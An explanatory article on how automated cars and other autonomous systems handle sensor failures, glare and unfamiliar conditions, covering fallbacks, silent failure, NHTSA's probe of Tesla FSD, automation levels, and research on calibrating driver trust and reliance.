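# How Users and Designers Understand Autonomous Systems When Sensors Fail or Conditions Are Abnormal

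## What does an autonomous system do when a sensor fails or the situation is unfamiliar?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for some period without a person directing each step. The most familiar examples are cars that steer themselves on motorways, but aircraft autopilots, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer are others. They all rely on inputs such as camera images, radar echoes, satellite positions or the text of a web page. The people who use and build these systems mostly see them operate in ordinary conditions and base their expectations on that.

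An anomaly is any condition outside normal operation, such as a sensor failure, an input unlike the system's training data, or a rare event. Some anomalies leave an obvious trace inside the machine, but much of the difficulty for users and designers comes from those that leave none.

### Kinds of anomaly

| Sensor failure | What reaches the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Nothing | A connector on a drone shakes loose and position updates stop |
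| Blockage | A signal with part of the scene missing | Wet snow packs over the radar in a car's front bumper |
| Glare | An image with washed-out areas | Low sun shines straight into a windscreen camera |
| Stuck value | The same number, over and over | Ice locks the small vane that measures the angle at which air meets an aircraft's wing |
| Drift | A number that creeps away from the truth | A warehouse robot's gyroscope gathers error until its heading is several degrees out |
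| False value | A plausible number that is wrong | Satellite signals bounce off tall buildings and place a delivery robot on the wrong side of the street |

Sensor dropout is easy to detect because a timer can raise a fault when expected data doesn't arrive. An iced vane is much harder to detect because it still outputs an angle within the valid range, and in steady flight a healthy vane would output nearly the same angle.

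An input can be out of distribution even when every sensor is working. A camera may deliver a sharp picture of a lorry lying on its side across the road, but the recognition software learned from pictures of upright lorries and has no good match for the pale rectangle of the roof. A rare event can cause problems even when the people and vehicles in the picture all look ordinary. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, gives the example of emergency responders who reroute motorway traffic to an exit after a serious crash. A feature built for traffic jams has no means of following their directions.

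These categories overlap in practice. An image half washed out by sunlight is a sensor failure, and it is also an out-of-distribution input for software trained mostly on clear images.

### A camera facing the low sun

For example, a car might be driving west late in the afternoon, steering and braking by itself using only cameras, with a person behind the wheel. As the sun sinks into the camera's field of view over several minutes, the car can at first compensate by shortening the camera's exposure, much as it would run the wipers in rain or switch on the headlights after dark. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the carmaker Tesla, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, reserves the term "reduced visibility conditions" for those that the vehicle cannot clear.

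Shortening a camera's exposure only helps with glare up to a point. An exposure short enough to control the sun's brightness leaves the rest of the picture dark, and a grey car ahead loses its contrast with the road. The software then has to detect the glare and respond, and in its letter NHTSA asks Tesla how long each step takes. It wants the time from glare entering the view to detection, from detection to the software either staying engaged or disengaging, from detection to any alert, and from alert to disengagement. It also asks how the car brakes and steers in the meantime.

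Detection, decision, alert and the driver's response must all fit into the time before impact. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead, five seconds away. If detection, decision and alert together take three and a half seconds, the car is 45 metres from the obstacle when the driver receives the alert. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres, so the driver could not stop in time even with an instant response.

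The car can carry on as before, carry on with reduced ability, hand control to the person, or stop.

A system that doesn't detect glare carries on as before. NHTSA has investigated this in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only assistance system that, despite its name, requires a supervising driver. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, among about 2.4 million vehicles. The crashes involved common conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants. In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one. The cars had a degradation monitor, which judges whether the system's own sensing or competence is impaired. Tesla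 began work on an update to the monitor the day after reporting the fatal crash, and the company's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

It is hard to tell from nine crashes how often this happens. NHTSA thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and the count leaves out every occasion when the monitor worked and a driver took over in time. The agency describes its findings as concerns, and in July 2026 it still referred to an "alleged defect".

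In degraded operation, a system carries on with reduced ability. A car might slow down, leave a longer gap and stop changing lanes. How much it can still do depends on its other sensors. Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, so that losing one does not stop the job from being done. A second camera beside the first helps if one lens cracks but does little against the sun, which dazzles both. Radar, which measures distance and speed from radio echoes, works in glare.

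Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise sensors. Suppose that, in glare, a camera puts the vehicle ahead at 50 metres with a typical error of 5 metres, and the radar puts it at 60 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its squared error gives 59.6 metres, close to the radar's figure. But this works only if the weights reflect the effect of the glare. If the software still uses the camera's fair-weather error of 1 metre, the two readings count equally and the estimate drops to 55 metres. A system with redundant sensors therefore still needs to detect when one is impaired.

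A second sensor also has drawbacks. When camera and radar disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing between them, and a stray radar echo from a bridge or sign can make a car brake unnecessarily. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. NHTSA has since asked for all the material behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of camera-only sensing in the nine crashes. It has also asked about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they also increased missed detections.

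When degraded operation is not good enough, the system needs a fallback, which is whatever happens once it can no longer do its task. One fallback is a hand-over, in which the car issues a take-over request asking a person to resume control. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a reference document from the vehicle engineers' professional body, SAE International, describes a similar case. A radar fails, and the system asks the person to intervene, then keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down so that the change of control can be orderly.

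Stopping doesn't require a person, but not every machine can do it. An airliner at cruising altitude cannot stop, so its autopilot hands control to the pilots. A small drone that loses its satellite position can often hover or land. A software agent can stop and wait, although leaving a job half done may cause problems. A system can also use one response after another, such as when a car asks the driver to take over and stops itself if nobody responds.

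### Why a learned system can be wrong without a fault

Engineers often design simple sensors so that faults are easy to detect. Many industrial instruments send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. Because the lowest reading is 4 milliamperes, a cut wire, which carries no current, can't be mistaken for a valid reading.

A learned perception system generally has no such reserved value and returns an answer for any image. It is usually a neural network, a program whose designers adjust a very large number of internal settings until its answers match a set of labelled examples. In one common design, the network computes a raw score for each category, raises the constant e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs add up to one and look like probabilities. If a sun-bleached patch of an image gets raw scores of 6 for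 "open road", 2 for "vehicle" and 1 for "pedestrian", the output for open road is 98 percent.

That 98 percent only compares open road with the two other categories. It doesn't measure whether the patch resembles anything in the training pictures, and "none of these" gets no share unless the designers made it a category. Perhaps worse for a driver, the system can report no vehicle ahead both when the road is empty and when glare hides the vehicles on it, with no sign of a fault in the output.

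Simple sensors can also fail without reporting a fault, as a vane does when it ices over. Designers can add a monitor that detects degradation by checking the image or the network's uncertainty, but these monitors have had mixed success.

### Silent and announced failure

When a system announces a failure, the person in charge can respond to it. In another of SAE International's examples, a camera fails in a feature that only steers. The feature switches itself off and shows a message in the centre console, and the driver must take over steering immediately. The handover is abrupt but leaves little doubt about who is steering.

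A silent failure is one that the system does not report to the people who depend on it. The steering and display seem normal, so the person has no new reason to look up. Some failures need no report because anyone would feel them. For example, a broken tie rod, a link in the steering, makes the car pull hard to one side. By contrast, SAE International does not expect a person to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. Glare is an intermediate case, because the driver can tell that the sun is dazzling but not what the camera has lost. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to avert the hazard.

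An alert that comes just before impact helps the person in charge barely more than no alert at all, and a faint alert may not help much more. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency has asked what testing supported the change.

SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses in an assistance system that come from the limits of its design. A working camera that stops detecting a vehicle in glare arguably falls under that exclusion. If so, the system has no malfunction to report, but the driver needs to know about the lapse as urgently as about a malfunction.

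When a system gives no warning, what people do depends on what they already expect of it. A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system does, how it does it and within what limits. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) gives what it calls the most commonly adopted definition of trust, which is the attitude that an automated system will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of depending on the system, for instance by looking away from the road, and it can differ from the trust that people state. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current conditions, and researchers have several ways of measuring this match. If conditions change during the day, trust that suited the car earlier may become overtrust, and a silent failure gives the driver no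 cue to revise it.

### Who has to respond

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the differences between Levels 2, 3 and 4 determine who must deal with the dazzled camera. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives official definitions. A Level 2 system can control steering and speed together, but the driver must remain fully and continuously engaged. FSD is a partial automation system at this level, so the driver is supposed to catch the problem whether or not an alert sounds. A Level 3 system does all of the driving in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take back control when prompted. A Level 4 system does all of the driving within its limits without needing anyone ready to take over, so its occupants are passengers.

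SAE International likens the duty at Level 3 to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having watched it. Silent failure is therefore especially awkward at Level 3, because the arrangement depends on the system giving an alert. A Level 4 car may still prompt someone to drive, but safety does not depend on whether they do. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes, in everyday wording, between having to drive "in order to maintain safety" and having to drive to reach the destination.

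The levels describe roles, but people might not perform them. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition, makes explicit that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver.

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers built it for. For example, the domain might be limited to driving at low speed on controlled-access motorways in fair weather. The car needs a fallback when it leaves the domain, just as it does when a part breaks. Whether low sun falls outside the domain depends on what the designers specified, and the specification helps only if the car can detect that it has left the domain.

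When a vehicle's fallback is to stop, it aims to reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. The definition does not specify where the vehicle stops. The international standards body ISO (2024) distinguishes stopping in the traffic lane from stopping on the road shoulder. Its standard covers the manoeuvre but not how the vehicle detects that it is needed.

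A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that where a car stops matters a good deal. In its example, a Level 4 car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in its lane may be the best it can do. The rest of the car is sound, however, and a working driving system would have reached the shoulder. If the best available stop always counts as a minimal risk condition, then any car that reliably halts qualifies as Level 4, and Level 3 ceases to exist. The post therefore proposes separate terms for the condition that a damaged system can attain and the condition that people should expect of a working one. This requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which the post concedes is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. For a Level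 4 car dazzled by low sun, the expected stop would be on the shoulder, but the attainable one might be in the lane, where following drivers face the same glare.

The international rules now being introduced keep some of this latitude. A vendor's summary, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, describes a global technical regulation that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026. The regulation separates features that need a person in reserve from features that do not. If that person fails to respond, the car must bring itself to what the rules call a "mitigated risk condition". A parallel regulation for type approval will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Draft guidance on the rules, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the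 highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible end states. Under this guidance, the choice is expected to vary with the situation and with what the system can do.

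## How can one tell whether trust is calibrated?

A person supervising an autonomous system often has to judge when to step in, and that judgement rests partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave the account of appropriate trust on which much later research builds. It describes a case of overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. It also describes undertrust, where trust falls short of what the system can do, in some paper mills whose operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

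Trust that is calibrated overall can still have poor resolution or specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, so it is poor if a system's success rate falls from 99% to 60% and the user's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver might trust a car to keep its lane but not to brake for a stationary lorry. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust would drop when low sun enters the camera's view and recover when the road turns away from the sun.

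Lee and See also say that people base trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended. A driver who has used a camera-only car for a year in clear weather has only favorable information about its performance. If the driver also knows that the car depends on cameras, they can infer, before ever seeing it fail, that fog will impair it. Knowing that the designers meant the feature for fair weather would lead to the same conclusion.

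### Right on average, wrong in fog

Suppose a driving system handles 99.9% of situations in clear weather and 90% in fog, and that 95% of situations occur in clear weather and 5% in fog. Its overall success rate is 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 99.4%. A user who believes that the system handles 99.4% of situations in any weather is right on average, but this belief is only half a percentage point too low in clear weather and 9.4 points too high in fog.

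Suppose that a failure is 100 times as bad as having to take over, and that taking over always prevents the failure. The user should then take over whenever the risk of failure exceeds 1%, because the expected harm of not doing so is greater. The risk is 0.1% in clear weather and 10% in fog. The user estimates it at 0.6% in all conditions and so never takes over, even in fog, when they should.

| Policy | Cost of 950 clear-weather situations | Cost of 50 foggy situations | Total |
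|---|---|---|---|
| Never take over | 95 | 500 | 595 |
| Take over only in fog | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| Always take over | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The user lacks temporal specificity, and the resulting mistake leads to a loss of 450 units per thousand situations, all of it in fog. General caution would increase the loss. If a warning lowered the user's belief to 98.9% in all weather, the perceived risk would be 1.1%, just over the threshold, and the user would take over every time, for a loss of 1,000 units.

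Users may be slow to learn from experience how reliable the system is in fog. A user's first hundred situations include about five in fog. If the system has a 90% chance of handling each one, about 59% of users (0.9 to the fifth power) would have seen no failure in fog by then. For similar reasons, Walker, Forster and colleagues argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations rather than by hours or kilometres. They also point out that the same driver's trust can be well calibrated in some situations and badly calibrated in others, particularly new ones.

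### Three ways to measure the match

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments on calibration and kept 96. To qualify, a study had to assess people's trust, define what the system could do, and compare the two. They left out studies that only measured whether an explanation changed trust, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do.

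In the fog example, an advertisement that raised the user's belief from 99.4% to 99.9% would make it exactly right in clear weather but widen the error in fog to 9.9 percentage points. A trust questionnaire would record only the increase. Studies of how trust grows with use have the same problem. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, for the first time. Over ten drives in two months, trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. That curve alone doesn't show whether the drivers were learning what the system can do or becoming overconfident in it.

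The most common way to measure calibration among the studies in the Wischnewski survey is to compare trust in more and less reliable systems. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave participants systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. If people trust the more reliable systems more, they can evidently tell them apart. But the comparison is relative, so people could still overtrust all the systems. There is also no natural way to convert trust ratings into success rates. If one group gives a 90% reliable system 6 out of 7 and another gives a 60% reliable system 5 out of 7, it isn't clear which group's trust, if either, is calibrated.

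Other researchers correlate trust with reliability, sometimes by varying the reliability each participant experiences. This comes closer to the definition of calibration because it tests whether trust follows capability. But a correlation doesn't measure how far trust moves or where it starts. Suppose systems succeed 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a person estimates 90%, 92%, 94% and 96%. The correlation is perfect, yet every estimate is too high and the resolution is poor. Merritt and colleagues, who used such a measure, acknowledged that people whose trust changes dramatically with reliability might be overreacting.

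A third approach measures how far behaviour departs from ideal reliance. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking the images themselves or by delegating them to an automated aid, with credit for speed and accuracy. The experimenters knew the aid's reliability, so they could calculate how many images a participant ought to delegate. Delegating more than that number, say 18, might count as overtrust, and delegating fewer, say 10, as undertrust. The ideal number gives researchers a fixed point from which to measure error in either direction, which a comparison or a correlation does not.

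This method has its own weaknesses. As Wischnewski and colleagues note, a participant may delegate to save effort rather than out of trust. The method also requires a person who can accept or reject what the system does case by case, which a passenger in a driverless car cannot do. The ideal behavior depends on the penalties that the experimenter assigns. If taking over in fog carried a penalty of 20 units instead of 1, perhaps because the driver had to wake up first, the threshold for taking over would be a 20% risk, and never taking over would be the right policy. The experimenter also has to score the rare condition separately, because the user in the fog example behaves ideally in 95% of situations and would otherwise get a good score.

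### Relying the right amount at the wrong time

A count of take-overs can mislead even when it matches the ideal number, because people may be taking over in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for people who can follow either an AI system's recommendation or their own judgement. It distinguishes two kinds of loss. One comes from relying on the system too much or too little, and the other from failing to tell when the system is better and when the person is.

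Their method compares four payoffs:

- *R* is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows the odds in each case.
- *R*₀ is the payoff of the better fixed policy, either always following the system or never following it.
- *B* is what the person actually achieves.
- *R*ₘ is the best anyone could achieve while following the system as often as that person does.

The reliance loss is (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀), and the discrimination loss is (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀). Both are fractions of *R* − *R*₀, which is how much good judgement could add to the better fixed policy.

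In the fog example, counting costs as negative payoffs per thousand situations, *R* is −145 and *R*₀ is −595, so good judgement can add 450. For the user who never takes over, *B* and *R*ₘ are both −595, so the reliance loss is 1 and the discrimination loss is 0. Another user might take over in 5% of situations, which is the ideal rate, but choose them at random. The reliance loss is then 0, but this user fails to take over in most of the fog and takes over needlessly in clear weather. The resulting payoff is about −615, slightly worse than never taking over, and the discrimination loss is about 1.04.

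These labels do not necessarily identify the psychological cause of the loss. The user who never takes over has failed to see that fog is riskier, yet the calculation attributes the whole loss to reliance, because someone who always relies on the system makes no distinctions that can be assessed.

Working in payoffs also weights errors by their consequences. An unnecessary take-over in clear weather wastes 0.9 units on average and a missed one in fog wastes 9, but a tally of correct and incorrect decisions treats them as equal. Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three well-known experiments on AI advice and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

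### What the experiments have found

Of the studies in the 96 papers, 61 took place in laboratories and 40 online; Wischnewski and colleagues found none in the field. The laboratory studies had 72 participants on average; 29 explicitly recruited students and only eight recruited experts. Some researchers varied the conditions as well as the reliability figure. Helldin and colleagues, for instance, used snow in a driving simulator to impair the automated car's performance.

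The lack of field studies matters a good deal for research on anomalies. Many of the experiments used systems that failed in 10% to 40% of cases, which gave participants many failures to learn from in one session. A commercial system might work for months before it encounters thick fog. The experiments leave largely untested whether people who readily distinguish 60% from 90% reliability in a laboratory would notice a fall from 99.9% to 90% on the road.

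Without help, participants generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones. But some studies found that people trusted poor systems too much and good systems too little, which is what weak resolution would produce. People were often slow to adjust their trust when reliability changed. Displays of the system's confidence and updates on its reliability improved calibration in several experiments but sometimes increased workload. Explanations helped in some studies and made no difference in others.

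Part of this inconsistency may come from the measurements. Only 18 papers measured behaviour against an ideal, so a successful intervention often means only that people could tell better systems from worse ones. Many of the questionnaires distinguish performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analysed them separately. Those who did found that an intervention could change one without changing another. Averaging them could hide, for example, that a driver trusts the designers' intentions more but the car's ability in fog no more than before.

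Reviews of AI more broadly have found similar inconsistency. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) reviewed 65 papers, selected from 1,697 search results, and found that they defined the same terms differently. One paper defined appropriate trust as the match between the system's reliability and the user's trust in it. Another defined it as the share of tasks in which people followed correct predictions and rejected incorrect ones, which amounts to the accuracy of their final decisions. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), much research still measures trust with a single overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability.

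In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed research published up to 2025 and found, among 729 search results, 22 studies that objectively measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. By their count, interventions had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven used simulated AI.

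The reviewed studies also disagreed about what appropriate reliance is. Ten took the traditional view that people rely appropriately when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. But under this view, a person who had already chosen the right answer before the system gave it counts as relying well even if they ignored the advice. Another ten studies avoided this problem by recording people's decisions before and after the advice. They counted how often people who started wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. The remaining two assessed whether the system's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. Recording a decision before the advice works for a doctor reading a scan but suits driving poorly, because a driver rarely has time to write down what they would have done before the car does it.

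Some studies described in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) count reliance as appropriate if people follow the system more when its stated confidence is high. Many of them found that reliance became better calibrated by this standard but task performance did not improve. The standard is also dangerous in abnormal conditions, because a learned system can report 98% confidence that the road is open when glare is hiding a vehicle. It would count a driver's reliance on that figure as appropriate even though the driver would hit the vehicle.

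### Trust or reliance?

Some researchers think designers should focus on people's behaviour instead of trying to calibrate their trust. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, argues that behaviour is concrete and measurable, whereas researchers can measure trust only indirectly, through people's inconsistent reports. He cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance raised people's stated trust without a matching change in how they used the system.

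Later reviews support the claim that trust and behaviour are only loosely connected. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's stated trust in automation and their dependence on it, meaning how often they used it or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. In a journal review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that raising a system's reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. A study that relied on ratings alone could therefore overstate how much people's behaviour had changed.

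The average of 0.15 needs some caution because the individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and a few came from experiments with six participants. They also compare different people. One driver may habitually rate their trust at 5 and another at 6, yet each might watch the road more closely when their own trust falls. A low correlation between people does not rule out this change within a person, which is what matters when fog comes down.

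Trust may be more closely related to where people look. After excluding one study that measured clicks instead of eye movements, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted a system more tended to watch it less. Walker and colleagues say that Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between trust and monitoring in automated driving, but Patton's table gives the correlations in that 35-person study as −0.25 and −0.27, or about 6% to 7% of the variation.

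There is still a case for measuring trust. Lee and See treat it as an attitude that guides reliance without determining it, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. A driver might take over in fog only because they enjoy driving in it. That would be the right behaviour, but they might leave the car in control on the next foggy evening, when they are tired. Another driver might know the risk but be too busy to act on it. Better information could help the first driver but would do little for the second. Reliance is the better measure of safety, since an attitude cannot by itself cause a crash, but a designer who measures only reliance may choose the wrong remedy.

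Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a system's predictions. In practice, then, the two sides may be arguing over the same data. Their larger objection, which applies to both, is that calibration assumes that someone knows which outputs are correct, that the standard of correctness does not change, and that the possible choices and outcomes are known in advance. Decision theorists call a problem that meets these conditions a small world. In a large world, some of the possible outcomes are unknown, and there may be no probability for a person's trust to match. According to Benk and Sokol, this criticism also applies to the framework of Guo and colleagues, because it works only once the decision problem has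 been defined.

The fog example is a small world because it stipulates the 90% success rate and the consequences of a failure. Engineers could estimate such figures for fog or glare by testing, so calibration remains a workable goal in those conditions. They have no comparable figures for emergency responders waving motorway traffic towards an exit, or for an event that nobody has thought of. Benk and Sokol point out that people can handle uncertainty in ways other than deciding how far to trust a system, such as adopting a rule beforehand. A driver who takes over whenever the scene looks unfamiliar does not need to know the system's success rate, but does need to recognise when the scene is unfamiliar.

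## What do users expect the system to do when something goes wrong?

Most people who use an autonomous system have never seen it lose a sensor, but they still have some idea of what would happen if it did. Walker and colleagues (2023) suggest that a new driver's first mental model of an automated car comes from the driver's personality, the media and other people. Driving the car then corrects the model, but only for the situations the driver encounters.

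### Extending ordinary performance to rare conditions

A driver whose car has slowed for every vehicle ahead has some reason to expect it to slow for a deer. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla Model X* (Momen, de Visser and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case from a study at the United States Air Force Academy. Groups of two or three people drove three 12.8-mile loops of campus roads using Autopilot, Tesla's system for keeping a car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic. The drivers had watched a five-minute training video and answered questions about the features. When a deer crossed in front of one group, the driver waited for the car to stop by itself and took over at the last minute when it didn't.

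This example involves only one driver, and Momen and colleagues inferred the expectation from the driver's behaviour. Their recordings also suggest where people get such ideas. In 17 of the 18 groups whose conversations they analysed, people pooled observations and stories about automated cars, such as a son who loved his Tesla and a podcast about Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's taxis need nobody at the wheel, so they are poor evidence about a system that needs constant supervision. Ten groups tested the car themselves. One driver wondered what it would do about a cyclist, noticed that no cyclist had appeared on the display, and intervened.

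Drivers may forget a limitation they have only read about. In Beggiato and colleagues' cruise-control experiment, drivers read the relevant section of the manual before their first drive. Citing that experiment, Walker and colleagues say that limitations drivers never encounter on the road disappear from their mental models. After a year of clear weather, a driver could therefore know less about the system's limits in fog than when they bought the car.

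Still, people don't simply assume that a car that can handle traffic can handle everything. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) studied 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never driven or ridden in a Level 2 car. Participants rated how much they agreed that the car could handle each of twelve situations without them, from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning full agreement. Each then drove a Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo on public roads for about 20 minutes and rated the situations again.

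| Situation | Before driving | Just after | What the 2016 cars could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average motorway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | Coped |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | Coped |
| Motorway curve | 3.63 | 2.81 | Sometimes left the lane in tight curves |
| Following a motorcycle | 3.50 | 3.43 | Volvo's system could not detect motorcycles |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | Had more trouble detecting lane markings |
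| Lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | Could not merge by themselves |
| Deer crosses | 2.69 | 2.20 | Had no animal detection |
| Roadworks with extra yellow markings | 2.01 | 1.85 | Performed poorly |

Even before driving, participants rated the cars 1.25 points lower in heavy rain than in average traffic. But a question and a picture prompted them to consider the rain, and a driver has no such prompt when the weather worsens. A good experience in traffic also did not increase trust in how the cars would handle rarer events. Trust in ordinary driving rose, but trust in the deer situation fell, although no participant had encountered a deer.

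The drive may not fully explain the change in ratings, because each session opened with a presentation, and an expert in the front passenger seat explained what the car could do. The result for rain, the situation closest to a sensor failure, is also the weakest. Walker and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of 0.004 because they were testing twelve situations, and the overall test for rain missed it, with a p-value of 0.039. Two weeks later, the average rating for rain had gone back up to 2.71.

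### Assuming that the car finds hard what people find hard

The same ratings indirectly test whether people judge a machine by what humans find difficult. A motorway curve takes a person little effort, but a car braking hard ahead demands a fast reaction. Before driving, participants trusted the cars slightly more in the curve. The cars were actually better at handling the braking car, and after driving, participants trusted them over a point more in that situation than in the curve.

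People can follow a motorcycle about as easily as a car. But in a study by Lenkeit that Walker and colleagues cite, collision-warning systems failed to detect motorcycles adequately in more than 40% of cases, compared with about 4% for cars. In Walker and colleagues' own study, participants' trust in the automation when following a motorcycle barely changed after the drive and fell only in a questionnaire two weeks later.

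Situations that are hard for people are sometimes hard for the system too. Yellow road markings laid over white ones can confuse both people and cameras, and participants correctly gave roadworks the lowest rating. The evidence that participants judged the system by their own difficulty is only suggestive, because nobody asked them how hard they would find each situation themselves. If people do judge this way, it would mislead drivers most when the conditions that impair a sensor differ from those that impair a person. For example, packed snow can cover the radar in the bumper while the driver sees clearly through a clean windscreen.

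### Inferring limits from names and advertising

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) tested whether the names of Level 2 systems affect what people think is safe. The study used a 2018 telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which 2,005 American drivers each heard two of five product names, without the carmaker's name or any description. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

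About 800 people heard each name, so chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. However, some respondents may have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's product and answered based on news coverage. The questions were also about safe behaviour rather than failure. Someone who would let go of the wheel might expect the car to handle every problem, or only to give a warning in time to grab the wheel again.

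The names were also a poor guide to how the systems worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking.

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 200 users of Super Cruise, 202 of Autopilot and 202 of ProPILOT Assist. According to the European Transport Safety Council, in *US drivers admit to using semi-automated systems* (2022), 53% of the Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise users were the most confident, even though the name had suggested less capability to people who didn't use the system. This may reflect the systems' design or differences among their owners. Most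 Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, according to IIHS in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. Many of the drivers surveyed had also had to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected.

Evidence on advertising is weaker. Walker and colleagues suspect that news coverage and carmakers' claims inflated their participants' first ratings, and they quote a Tesla web page that opened with "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars". Their explanation is untested because they did not ask participants what they had seen or read.

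### What owners know about sensor limits

Safety+Health magazine's *AAA* reports on a 2018 survey of car owners by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety research body. A third of owners with automatic emergency braking did not realise that it relies on cameras or sensors that ice, snow or dirt can block. Nearly 80% of owners with blind-spot monitoring were unaware of its limitations or wrongly believed that it could accurately detect cyclists, pedestrians or vehicles passing at high speed. Drivers who don't know that automatic braking depends on a sensor have no reason to clean it or to leave a longer gap when it is dirty.

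Drivers who feel well informed about autonomous cars may not understand them any better. Streetsblog's *Most Drivers Don't Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) described a survey by the market researcher J.D. Power in which 37% of drivers, and 32% of Tesla owners, accurately understood what an autonomous car can and can't do. Those who reported knowing "a great deal" were less likely to answer correctly. The questions tested whether people could tell a self-driving car from an assisted one, which is more basic than knowing how either fails.

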